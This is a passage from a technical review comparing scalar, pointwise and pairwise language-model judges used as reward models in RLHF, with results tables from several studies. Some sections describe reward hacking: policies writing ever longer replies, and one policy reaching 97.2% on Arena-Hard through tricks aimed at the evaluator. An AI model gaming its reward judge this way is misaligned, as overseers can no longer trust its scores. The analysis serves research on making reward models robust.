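where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its weights. Halving every advantage cuts the bound to a quarter. Smaller steps should make training more stable, but they don't ensure that the steps go in the right direction. In the example, the trick still earned 0.23 when the responses were level, so a policy can learn it before saturation sets in.

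This argument does not require a judge that reads two responses. Xu and colleagues give the formula for a scalar model with an anchor, σ(r(a) − r(z)), which saturates in the same way, but they report no policy trained with it. Their baseline used ordinary scalar rewards, so Pairwise-RL changed the judge, the form of the reward and the input to the value network at once.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, did train policies with that formula. Their method averages it over up to ten reference responses, although one was enough for good results. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2. With the raw scalar reward, training collapsed and the policy won 0.1% of the time. With the formula, it won 70.8%. Rescaling the rewards to lie between zero and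 one, without reference responses, gave 67.0%, so most of the benefit came from limiting the reward.

The same idea appeared a year earlier in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which takes the logarithm of the sigmoid. That version has an upper limit but no lower limit, and it reached only 47.6% in Fu and colleagues' test.

Their results don't apply directly to Pairwise-RL, whose baseline did not collapse. One of their four base models didn't collapse with raw rewards either, and the anchored reward made little difference for that model. They also found a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no value network to destabilize. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also undo much of the saturation, because it enlarges small gaps between rewards. Even so, a scalar model can clearly get a large part of the protection that Xu and colleagues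 describe.

The closest experiment to the missing control used a companion chatbot. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter scalar model on the same preferences as a pairwise judge of empathy. When trained on the scalar model's raw scores, the policy began to write ever longer replies after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was instead the probability of beating a fixed reference response, this reward hacking began at about 4,000 samples, so the reference delayed it but did not prevent it. Replacing the probability with a simple win or loss also delayed it.

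With the pairwise judge, the reward rose steadily and reply length didn't grow out of control. On the team's own test set, the scalar model scored 98.0% and the larger of two pairwise judges scored 93.3% (counting only verdicts that were right in both orders), so higher accuracy there doesn't explain the result. This is some evidence that the judge itself matters, not just the anchor. But the pairwise judge also reasoned in writing before its verdict, gave a reward of one or zero, and was used with a second reward for sounding human, so joint input is only one possible reason for the difference.

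Another ByteDance paper, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports less favorable results. It shares three authors with Xu and colleagues' paper and came out five days earlier. Its pairwise judge also used anchors that a scalar model had picked from the starting model's samples. Test scores on the tasks it judged improved until about step 2,100 and then fell, much as they did with a Bradley–Terry model. When the judge compared responses with known correct answers, scores improved until about step 2,800. When a program checked the answers, scores kept improving throughout training. The rewards covered different kinds of task, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.

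Shen and colleagues also found that the policy's responses scored above 0.5 on about 90% of newly collected prompts, which should mean that they beat the anchor. When the team read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the anchor, and that hacking became more frequent and severe as the reward rose. Saturation limits how much a policy gains from winning by a wide margin, but it doesn't correct the judge when it picks the wrong winner.

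ByteDance nevertheless used a pairwise yes/no judge for open-ended tasks in the model that *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes. The paper reports more stable training but gives no figures. It suggests that the judge's rewards contain fewer extreme values than a scalar model's, so they mix better with the rewards from automatic checks on math and code. Putting a scalar model's score difference through a sigmoid would also remove the extreme values. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a later system that also rewards a policy for beating a fixed reference, but its judge reasons before scoring, and the score includes a length penalty.

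## Meta's comparison of pointwise, pairwise and three-way rewards

ByteDance's experiment changed several things at once. Researchers at Meta ran a simpler comparison, in which one model judged responses one, two or three at a time. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) report it in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* as part of their work on RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model).

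### One judge, four kinds of reward

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and the judge was the same model with no special training. The team trained the policy with GRPO on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled eight responses to each prompt. In each call, the judge reasoned in writing and then scored every response it was shown. A response's reward was its average score across all the calls that included it, so the reward reflected how far apart the scores were, which a count of wins would not.

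The team trained four policies this way. In the pointwise version, the judge read each response alone. In the pivot version, it read each one beside the same randomly chosen member of the group. In the other two versions, it read every pair of responses or every set of three.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 2 then measured how often each policy's responses beat those of a baseline model, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as evaluators. The first AlpacaEval column adjusts for response length. Brackets show the error margins for Arena-Hard.

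| Reward | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.4% (−0.6 to +0.7) | 6.9% (−1.0 to +1.1) | 37.5% | 39.2% |
| Pointwise | 5.3% (−0.7 to +0.8) | 12.4% (−1.6 to +1.4) | 40.1% | 46.2% |
| Pivot | 6.3% (−0.8 to +0.8) | 13.9% (−1.3 to +1.2) | 41.0% | 42.8% |
| All pairs | 8.5% (−0.8 to +0.8) | 14.7% (−1.4 to +1.8) | 43.9% | 49.2% |
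| Triplets | 10.1% (−0.9 to +1.0) | 13.1% (−1.4 to +1.8) | 42.0% | 48.1% |

On the hard prompts, the policy trained on triplets won nearly twice as often as the one trained on pointwise scores. On the other tests, the policy trained on all pairs did best, and the one trained on triplets did slightly worse.

Adjusting for length lowered the pointwise policy's win rate by 6.1 points, which suggests that the policy won partly by writing longer responses. But the all-pairs and triplet policies also dropped, by 5.3 and 6.1 points. Only the pivot policy's drop, 1.8 points, was close to the untrained model's 1.7.

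### Which differences exceed the error margins

If the errors in two win rates are independent, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. For triplets against all pairs on the hard prompts, that is √(0.9² + 0.8²) = 1.2 points, and the difference is 1.6. The same calculation for the other steps gives:

| Comparison | Hard prompts: difference (margin) | Creative writing: difference (margin) |
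|---|---|---|
| Pointwise minus untrained | −1.1 (1.0) | +5.5 (1.9) |
| Pivot minus pointwise | +1.0 (1.1) | +1.5 (1.9) |
| All pairs minus pivot | +2.2 (1.1) | +0.8 (1.8) |
| Triplets minus all pairs | +1.6 (1.2) | −1.6 (2.3) |
| All pairs minus pointwise | +3.2 (1.1) | +2.3 (2.0) |

On the hard prompts, all pairs clearly beat both the pivot and pointwise scoring, and triplets beat all pairs by slightly more than the margin. Pointwise training may have made the policy slightly worse. In creative writing, every kind of reward helped a great deal, but the lead of all pairs over pointwise scoring was the only difference between them that exceeded its margin, and it barely did.

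Aggarwal and colleagues give no margins of error for AlpacaEval, but with 805 prompts, a win rate could be off by about three points either way. The 3.8-point length-adjusted lead of all pairs over pointwise scoring is therefore suggestive at best, and the 1.9-point drop from pairs to triplets means little.

These margins also leave out random variation between training runs. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, describes computing such intervals by repeatedly resampling the benchmark's data, which accounts for chance in the choice of prompts. With only one reported policy for each kind of reward, a gap of a point or two could come from the training run itself.

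### More responses in view, or more judgments?

The judge also did far more work in some versions than in others. These are the counts for a group of eight responses:

| Reward | Judge calls | Scores per response |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 1 |
| Pivot | 14 | 2 (14 for the pivot itself) |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 14 |
| Triplets, one order each | 56 | 21 |

(Aggarwal and colleagues' results table lists 28 judgments for all pairs, but they also write that each response appears in 14 comparisons, which takes 56 calls.)

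Averaging more scores reduces noise, whether or not the judge uses the comparison. If a single score is typically off by two points out of ten, the average of 14 independent scores would be off by only about half a point. Eight responses from the same model may differ in quality by less than two points, so ranking them by one pointwise score each could easily put them in the wrong order.

The pivot version helps to separate the two explanations. Going from pointwise to pivot adds a second response to the judge's input but only raises the number of scores from one to two. The win rate on hard prompts rose by 1.0 point, which is within the margin. Going from the pivot to all pairs keeps the input at two responses but raises the number of scores from two to 14, and the win rate rose by 2.2 points. **The clear gain on hard prompts came from adding judgments, not from first adding a comparator.**

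This doesn't prove that averaging explains everything. With all pairs, the judge sees each response beside seven others, each of which may expose a different mistake, while a single pivot may expose none. The improvement from pairs to triplets is also hard to attribute to the number of calls, which may have been the same, although each response received 50% more scores with triplets.

Meta's comparison lacks a pointwise judge with the same budget. With 56 calls, such a judge could have scored each response seven times. If the budget were matched by the amount of text read instead, it could have scored each response 14 times, because a pair is longer than a single response. *IRPM* includes an equal-budget comparison of this kind.

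Repeated scoring might have especially helped the pointwise judge, depending on its scale. The pairwise prompt specifies scores from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The paper's only reference-free pointwise prompt specifies 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If the team also used that scale for open-ended prompts, all the responses in many groups would have tied. For instance, if each response had a 90% chance of scoring 1, all eight would score 1 in 43% of groups, and those groups would provide no training signal for GRPO. Averaging 14 such scores per response would allow 15 different values instead of two.

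Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a web summary of the work, describes the comparison as a test of "scaling up reward modeling compute." That description is fair, because the experiment shows that using more compute for judging can produce a better policy but doesn't isolate the benefit of showing the judge responses together.

The result may also be specific to small judges. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small models judging written reasoning fell to near-random guessing when they scored it pointwise, but stayed much steadier when they compared pairs. Qwen3-1.7B has the same weakness, at least in math. *RLLM*, a standalone version of the study by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, reports that it told correct solutions from incorrect ones only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 70.3% for Qwen3-32B. A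 larger judge might lose less by scoring responses one at a time, but the team ran the four-way comparison only with Qwen3-1.7B.

### A pairwise test for policies trained on pairs

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are themselves pairwise. Arena describes the original Arena-Hard as a comparison against a strong baseline model, which was GPT-4-0314 at the time. A policy trained on pairwise verdicts may learn whatever wins side-by-side comparisons, including the assertive tone that swayed Tripathi and colleagues' judges. These benchmarks could then reward the same habits and make the policy look better than it would to a user who reads only one response.

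The results don't fully fit this explanation. If matching the test's format alone explained them, the pivot policy should have done about as well as the all-pairs policy, since both judges read two responses, but on the hard prompts it did no better than the untrained model. The best policy on those prompts trained on triplets, which match the test less closely than pairs do. Pointwise rewards nearly doubled the win rate in creative writing, though their format doesn't match the test's at all. A shared bias could still have widened some of the gaps.

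*MENLO* (2025) gives some idea of how far model judges can overstate progress. The project, which shares its lead author with *RLLM*, measured how native-sounding responses were in 47 language varieties. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy using average scores from a pairwise judge, much like Meta's all-pairs reward, and compared it with its starting model. These are the results for the ten languages that people also rated:

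| Rater | Trained policy won | Trained policy lost | Gain on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained as a judge | 69.7% | 9.6% | +0.86 |
| People | 55.7% | 35.2% | +0.36 |

People agreed that the policy had improved, but by less than half as much. They also saw the responses in pairs, so the gap reflects a difference between models and people, not between pairwise and separate evaluation. *MENLO* includes no policy trained on pointwise scores, so it can't show whether pairwise training makes the exaggeration worse.

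A policy can also get a high win rate by using tricks aimed at the evaluator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained on pairwise rewards did this and scored 97.2% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. The four policies in Meta's comparison scored at most 10.1%, so nothing that extreme happened there. Meta could have removed the confound by asking people to rate responses from all four policies, with each person seeing only one response to a prompt.

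### Why math got a pointwise judge

Aggarwal and colleagues used pairwise rewards only for open-ended tasks. For math, their judge read one solution at a time and marked it correct or incorrect, sometimes checking it against a reference answer. They reason that a math solution is right or wrong regardless of the other solutions, while open-ended responses have no strict standard of correctness and are easier to assess by comparison. Pointwise judging also takes the least compute.

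They cite *MENLO* for the second half of this argument. *MENLO* had eight models grade responses from 1 to 5, one at a time or in pairs, and used the grades to predict which of two responses people preferred or whether they rated them equal. Grading in pairs raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, from 40.5% to 57.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 41.7% to 59.2% for GPT-4.1. Part of the gap is probably due to ties, which are common when whole-number grades are given separately, but the grades given in pairs also matched people's grades better.

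Showing the pointwise judges three graded responses was a poor substitute for giving them another response to compare against. Their grades improved, but their accuracy at predicting preferences changed by no more than three points in either direction. This is less encouraging for pointwise judging than Hsee and colleagues' experiment with CD players, where knowing the range was enough to make separate judgments agree with joint ones.

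However, *MENLO*'s annotators also saw both responses before rating them. Any contrast effect in their ratings became part of the labels used to score the judges, which gave the pairwise judges an advantage. The results show that pairwise judges better predict what people think when they compare responses, which may differ from what they would think of a single response.

There is also a case for the opposite assignment, comparing answers for correctness and evaluating them separately for tone. Hsee and Zhang's advice would favor it, and Dong and colleagues' pairwise classifier had its only large lead in math and code. But if all eight solutions are wrong, a judge that compares them may still give the least bad one a higher score, while an accurate pointwise judge gives them all zero. Meta reports no policy trained on pairwise rewards for math, so its results don't show which assignment is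 better.

### The comparison with scalar reward models

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained policies with two scalar reward models, Athene and Skywork-Reward-V2, each with 8 billion parameters. For the larger policy, Qwen3-8B, the generative judge was again the same model as the policy. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard:

| Reward | 1.7B policy, hard prompts | 1.7B policy, creative writing | 8B policy, hard prompts | 8B policy, creative writing |
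|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.4% | 6.9% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Athene (scalar) | 4.3% | 15.8% | 25.4% | 57.9% |
| Skywork (scalar) | 6.0% | 8.4% | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| Generative judge, pointwise | 5.3% | 12.4% | – | – |
| Generative judge, all pairs | 8.5% | 14.7% | 32.7% | 61.9% |

The all-pairs judge beat both scalar models on the hard prompts by more than the error margins, at both policy sizes. Its lead was smaller or absent elsewhere. With the small policy, Athene did slightly better in creative writing, though within the error margin. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the all-pairs judge led the better scalar model by less than a point at either size.

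The all-pairs judge differs from the scalar models in several ways at once. It reads two responses, reasons in writing, averages many scores and comes from a different model with different training. The pointwise judge also reasons in writing, but it reads one response and scores it once. It did no better than the scalar models overall, so written reasoning alone wasn't enough to beat them on open-ended tasks, at least for a judge about a fifth of their size.

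In math, two generative judges improved the small policy more than the best scalar model, AceMath, even though they scored each response separately. The policy averaged 35.2% on five sets of competition problems before training and 36.1% after training with AceMath. A pointwise Qwen3-1.7B judge raised the average to 38.8%, and a pointwise 32-billion-parameter judge that the team had trained on the policy's own solutions raised it to 43.4%. Comparing responses can't explain these gains, and written reasoning doesn't guarantee them, since the policy averaged only 35.7% when trained with Llama 3.1 8B, which also reasoned before scoring.

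## Pointwise judges trained from pairs: J1 and IRPM

Meta's pointwise judge for open-ended tasks had no special training. Training one is awkward because most preference data record which of two responses someone preferred, not how good each one was. Scalar reward models learn from such pairs using the Bradley–Terry loss. J1 and IRPM similarly use pairs to train judges that reason in writing. The judge scores each response alone, and training rewards it when the better response in a pair gets the higher score. After training, the judge can score a response without a second one to compare it with.

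### J1's consistency reward

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs, which they made without human labels. For 17,000 WildChat prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original prompt. For 5,000 math problems, the worse response was a solution with a wrong final answer. They started from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and trained them as judges with GRPO, using groups of five assessments of the same input.

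The simplest pairwise judge received a reward of 1 for picking the better response and 0 otherwise. Under a stricter rule, called the consistency reward, the judge read each pair in both orders and received 1 only if it picked the better response both times. A judge that always picks the first response would receive half the possible reward under the simple rule and none under the stricter one.

For the pointwise judge, Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two separate tasks. The judge read one response, reasoned about it and gave it a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. Both assessments received a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score, and 0 otherwise. The feedback is noisy because an accurate assessment of one response gets no reward if the judge badly overrates the other.

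The pointwise prompt also instructs the judge to describe an ideal answer, write one if possible, and compare the response with it. The judge produces this ideal itself, so it doesn't depend on the rival response.

The team tested the judges on two sets of pairs with objectively correct answers, PPE Correctness (12,700 pairs) and JudgeBench (350 pairs). Each cell below gives the PPE figure, then the JudgeBench figure. The last column counts reversed verdicts for pairwise judges and tied scores for pointwise ones.

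| Judge | Correct, one order | Correct, other order | Correct in both | Reversed or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise 8B, untrained | 54.7% / 67.4% | 54.1% / 42.3% | 30.2% / 32.3% | 44.1% / 37.4% |
| Pairwise 8B, trained on one order | 58.3% / 48.3% | 57.6% / 59.4% | 38.3% / 36.6% | 36.7% / 32.9% |
| Pairwise 8B, trained on both orders | 59.2% / 63.1% | 58.4% / 51.4% | 39.1% / 42.0% | 36.8% / 27.7% |
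| Pairwise 8B, consistency reward | 58.4% / 52.3% | 58.2% / 64.6% | 43.9% / 45.4% | 28.7% / 26.0% |
| Pairwise 70B, trained on both orders | 72.9% / 68.9% | 72.3% / 72.6% | 61.2% / 60.0% | 21.9% / 20.6% |
| Pointwise 8B, untrained | – | – | 42.9% / 46.3% | 25.1% / 26.9% |
| Pointwise 8B, trained | – | – | 53.8% / 57.7% | 9.4% / 8.0% |
| Pointwise 70B, trained | – | – | 65.0% / 60.0% | 13.7% / 16.6% |

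On PPE, the consistency reward cut reversals from 36.8% to 28.7%, but accuracy in each response order stayed about the same. On JudgeBench, accuracy still differed by 12 points between the two orders.

At 8 billion parameters, the trained pointwise judge is correct on 53.8% of PPE pairs when it must be right with the responses in both orders, against 43.9% for the most consistent pairwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging wins by this stricter measure, but the measure is harder on pairwise judges. A pairwise judge that guesses afresh each time is right in both orders only 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that gives random scores without ties is right 50% of the time.

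A fairer count gives half credit for a reversal or a tie, the average credit if a coin toss settled it. For a pairwise judge, this equals its accuracy averaged over the two orders.

| Size | PPE Correctness, pairwise | PPE Correctness, pointwise | JudgeBench, pairwise | JudgeBench, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (pairwise with consistency reward) | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| 70B (pairwise trained on both orders) | 72.6% | 71.9% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

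Most of the pointwise advantage disappears. The largest remaining gap, 3.2 points on JudgeBench, is about 11 pairs, and at 70 billion parameters the pairwise judge scores higher.

### Averaging several scores

Pairwise and pointwise judges can also assess the same responses repeatedly. Whitehouse and colleagues took the majority of 32 pairwise verdicts, or averaged 32 pointwise scores for each response. They also included PPE's 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses.

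| Size | Human preferences, pairwise | Human preferences, pointwise | Correctness, pairwise | Correctness, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| 70B | 67.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

The two designs now differ by less than two points in every comparison. Averaging helped the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge most. With a single score per response, it had matched human preferences only 50.6% of the time, probably because it gave both responses the same score in many pairs and ties counted as errors.

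A cycle in verdicts based on single samples doesn't prove that a judge's scores are context dependent, because written assessments vary from run to run and give each response a range of possible scores. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances. Then A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each with probability 5/9. These verdicts form a cycle, although no score depends on the comparator. All three responses average 5, so averaging enough samples turns the cycle into a three-way tie.

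Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pairwise judge that scored both responses instead of naming a winner. Its scores for the better and worse responses were further apart than the pointwise judge's, which Whitehouse and colleagues attribute to its being able to contrast the two directly. But wider gaps don't imply better rankings, and GRPO would cancel any uniform stretching of the scores in a group.

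### How IRPM rewards a score

J1's pointwise judge learns from one score for each response at a time. IRPM, short for intergroup relative preference modeling, compares several. The *IRPM* team wanted to avoid the cost of pairwise judging during policy training. Training on a pair works as follows:

1. The judge reads the prompt and the response that people chose, and writes four critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10.
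2. It does the same for the rejected response, without seeing the chosen one.
3. Each score for the chosen response earns +1 if it is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. Each score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the chosen response's average, and −1 otherwise.
4. GRPO computes advantages separately for the two sets of four critiques and updates the judge.

The pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people also rated how much better one response was. The team dropped pairs in which one response was only slightly better, which improved the 8-billion-parameter judge by 2.2 points. For pairs rated "much better," a score had to exceed the other response's average by one point to earn +1. This requirement added another 1.1 points.

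The team tried five reward formulas, and one of them made training collapse. It follows the Bradley–Terry model more closely than the others. Each score for the chosen response earns its average probability of beating the rejected response's scores:

reward(s) = average of σ(s − t) over the rejected response's scores t

Suppose the judge scores the chosen response 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the rejected one 6, 5, 5 and 4. The rejected response averages 5. Without the extra margin, the two formulas treat the chosen response's scores like this:

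| Score | Reward, compared with average | Advantage | Reward, as a probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 7 | +1 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1 | −1.73 | 0.50 | −1.51 |

Under the first formula, training discourages only the critique that failed to put the chosen response ahead. Under the second, it also discourages the critique that gave a 6, even though that score is above the rejected response's average. It encourages the critique that gave an 8 the most.

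The problem gets worse once the judge ranks the pair correctly every time. Suppose it gives the chosen response 9, 9, 8 and 8, and always gives the rejected one 3. The probabilities are about 0.998 for a 9 and 0.993 for an 8. GRPO divides each probability's small deviation from the mean by an equally small standard deviation, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training keeps pushing the scores up. A scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this problem, because the correction shrinks as the gap grows, falling below 1% of its maximum at a gap of five points. Under IRPM's other formula, all four scores earn +1, so their advantages are zero and training stops pushing them up.

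*IRPM* reports the same pattern. With the probability formula, the spread of scores for the same response kept growing until training became unstable. Counting how many of the rejected response's scores each score beat was more stable, but the scores still spread more than when each was compared with an average. Requiring a statistically clear lead gave the judge too few rewards to learn from. Comparing with the mean or the median worked best.

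In PaTaRM, Jian and colleagues also compare each sampled score with the other response's average, but they found that rewarding a wide gap too little can make the judge collapse. Their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training when every correctly ordered score earned 1.3, but training was stable when a lead of up to two points earned 1.2 and a larger one earned 1.4. This result is compatible with IRPM's if a judge must be rewarded for a clear lead but not for an ever larger one. PaTaRM's reward stops rising beyond two points, and IRPM never requires a margin of more than one. PaTaRM's judge also differs from IRPM's in writing its own criteria for each prompt and going through supervised training first. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to apply them, also using only pairwise preferences in its reinforcement learning stage. It bases scores on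 probabilities instead of yes/no tallies, which reduces ties.

### Separating written reasoning from joint input

Using the same 21,000 pairs and the same base model, Qwen3-32B, the *IRPM* team trained a scalar model, a pointwise generative judge and a pairwise generative judge:

| Judge | Responses read | Written reasoning | RMBench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | One | No | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
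| IRPM | One | Yes | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Pairwise generative judge | Two | Yes | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

The scalar model and IRPM each read one response, so joint input can't explain the 5.5-point gap between them. IRPM and the pairwise judge both reason in writing, and their averages differ by only 0.6 points. Someone who compared just the scalar model and the pairwise judge would see a gain of 6.1 points and might credit it to comparison, but **about nine-tenths of that gain was available without a comparator.**

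Reading the second response raised the score by 4.7 points on RMBench and lowered it by 3.5 on JudgeBench, for an average gain of 0.6. The JudgeBench loss is about 12 of 350 pairs, which could be chance. RMBench is much larger, so its result is less likely to be chance. The RMBench gain is somewhat surprising, because the benchmark varies the style of responses to mislead the judge, and style distracted the untrained pairwise judges in Tripathi and colleagues' tests. One possible explanation is that RMBench also tests sensitivity to small changes in content, which are easier to find when the responses are side by side.

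Differences in counting may distort the JudgeBench result too. The paper's main results list J1's 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge at 42.0% on JudgeBench, behind the 57.7% for an IRPM judge built on the same Llama model. But J1's figure counts only verdicts that were right in both orders, while IRPM's gives half credit for ties. J1's judge averaged 57.3% accuracy across the two orders. If the IRPM team also used the strict count for its own pairwise judge, the 71.1% in the table understates that judge's accuracy.

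Scoring a response twice can make up for not comparing it with another. When IRPM averaged two scores for each response, its accuracy on RMBench rose from 79.6% to 84.0%, about the same as the pairwise judge's accuracy with a single verdict. Ties fell from 5.1% to 1.5%, but a tie already earned half credit, so having fewer ties could have added at most 1.8 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from less noise in the scores. The pairwise judge might also have improved with more than one verdict.

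With a smaller base model, Qwen3-8B, the pairwise judge still led by 0.9 to 1.9 points on the average of the two benchmarks when both judges sampled the same number of assessments during training.

PaTaRM provides a more direct test of joint input. Jian and colleagues took judges that they had trained only to score single responses and asked them to compare two. These are the RewardBench results for the same judges used both ways:

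| Category | 8B, one response | 8B, two responses | 14B, one response | 14B, two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 87.7% | 89.6% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 74.3% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 82.6% |
| Safety | 87.2% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 87.8% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| Overall | 84.3% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.7% |

Seeing both responses helped in three of the four categories, and for the 8-billion-parameter judge the gain was by far the largest in math and code. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with judges that wrote no reasoning. Comparing responses therefore seems to help a judge assess correctness even when it can reason about each response in writing, although the need to break tied pointwise scores may explain some of the gain.

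### How much the critique contributes

Written reasoning explains only part of the 5.5-point gap between IRPM and the scalar model. IRPM also keeps the language model's original output layer instead of adding a reward head, reads a detailed scoring guide, and is trained with reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter version trained to give scores without critiques averaged 71.6 on the two benchmarks, compared with 74.0 for the version with critiques. If the effect is similar at 32 billion parameters, critiques account for less than half of the gap.

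Without training as a judge, Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it scores, averaged 72.9 as a pointwise judge, only slightly higher than the trained scalar model. Training it with IRPM added 4.2 points.

A good critique can expose a mistake without a correct solution for comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a physics response multiplied the speed of light by a frequency to find a wavelength, when it should have divided. The judge identified the error, gave the correct answer of about 635 nanometers, and scored the response 2 out of 10. To check whether the critiques matched the scores, the team had GPT-5 guess 2,000 scores from the critiques alone. The guesses correlated at 0.89 with the judge's actual scores. This shows that the critiques and scores agree, but not that the judge reached its score by writing the critique.

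Jian and colleagues provide further evidence that a pointwise generative judge can improve on a scalar model without reading a second response. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and had their matched 8-billion-parameter scalar model and generative judge each pick the best. When Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, random picks won 14.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the scalar model's picks won 14.7%, and the generative judge's picks won 20.0%. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the generative judge had no advantage, as both models' picks won 59.9%.

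### Policies trained with IRPM

Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 only as a judge. The *IRPM* team also trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B on questions from WebInstruct, a dataset of reasoning problems. The rewards came from IRPM, the scalar model Skywork, or one of two pairwise judges that reason in writing, RRM (from *Reward Reasoning Model*) and RM-R1. The team tested the policies on MMLU-Pro.

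The policy answered 47.9% of the questions correctly before training, 54.0% after training with one IRPM score per response, and 56.6% after training with the average of four scores. With one score, it beat the policies trained with Skywork and RRM. With four, it also beat the policy trained with RM-R1, which therefore probably scored between 54.0% and 56.6%.

The four-score version provides the kind of equal-budget test that was missing from Meta's comparison of reward formats. Scoring eight responses four times each takes 32 judge calls, the same number as RRM, and each call covers one response instead of two. At that budget, the pointwise judge produced the better policy.

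However, the judges differed in base model and training set size as well as input. RRM was trained on 420,000 examples, Skywork on 80,000, RM-R1 on 73,000 and IRPM on 21,000. The scalar model and pairwise judge that the team had trained from Qwen3-32B would have made better baselines. The results also lack error bars. MMLU-Pro questions have definite answers, so we can't infer from this comparison how the judges would do on tone or creative writing.

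A larger policy, Qwen2.5-14B, improved with IRPM from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An earlier project that based its reward on known answers reached 66.6% on MMLU-Pro and 43.4% on GPQA, with four times as much training data. On questions like these, a pointwise judge without the answers can evidently come close to a reward that uses them.

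The team also measured time. For this comparison, all three judges started from Qwen3-32B:

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Judge's time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours when training the policy. A developer who trains several policies with the same judge would save 61 hours on each one. The scalar model was the fastest by far. The best MMLU-Pro result came from averaging four IRPM scores, which takes as much compute as the pairwise judges and would use up most or all of the time saved.

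### What the judges inherit from their labels

A judge that scores one response at a time can still be influenced by comparisons through its training labels. The people who labeled HelpSteer3 compared two responses, so their choices may reflect how features look side by side, just as they can in a scalar model's training data. Written reasoning doesn't correct this, because training makes a critique less likely if its score disagrees with the label, even when the critique weighs polish as a person reading one response would.

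IRPM's extra margin could also pass on the distinction bias that Hsee and Zhang described. If people rate one response "much better" than another only because they compare the two directly, the judge still has to learn to score them a full point apart. It would then score each response without seeing the other, but the scores would exaggerate a difference that someone reading either response alone might barely notice. Dropping the slightly-better pairs probably removes some labels that depend on small contrasts, but it doesn't change how people rated the remaining pairs.

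J1's labels avoid this problem because nobody compared the responses. For math, the better solution is the one with the correct answer. For open-ended prompts, the team assumed that an answer to the original prompt is better than an answer to an altered one. These pairs train the judge to detect whether a response fits the prompt, but train it less to choose between two relevant answers that differ in tone or depth. Its scores may therefore depend less on contrast effects and more on how the team made the worse responses.

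Neither method directly teaches a judge to use the same scale for different prompts, and nor does the Bradley–Terry loss. IRPM's prompt includes a scoring guide that describes what scores in each range mean, which may help. A shift in scale between prompts makes no difference under GRPO, but a developer who discarded every response scoring below 6, whatever the prompt, would need a consistent scale.

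## How policies learned to exploit pointwise and pairwise judges

A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of responses may not remain reliable in training, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of response. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, trained policies against pointwise judges and then against pairwise ones, and used a much stronger model to check the results.

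### A strong judge as the standard

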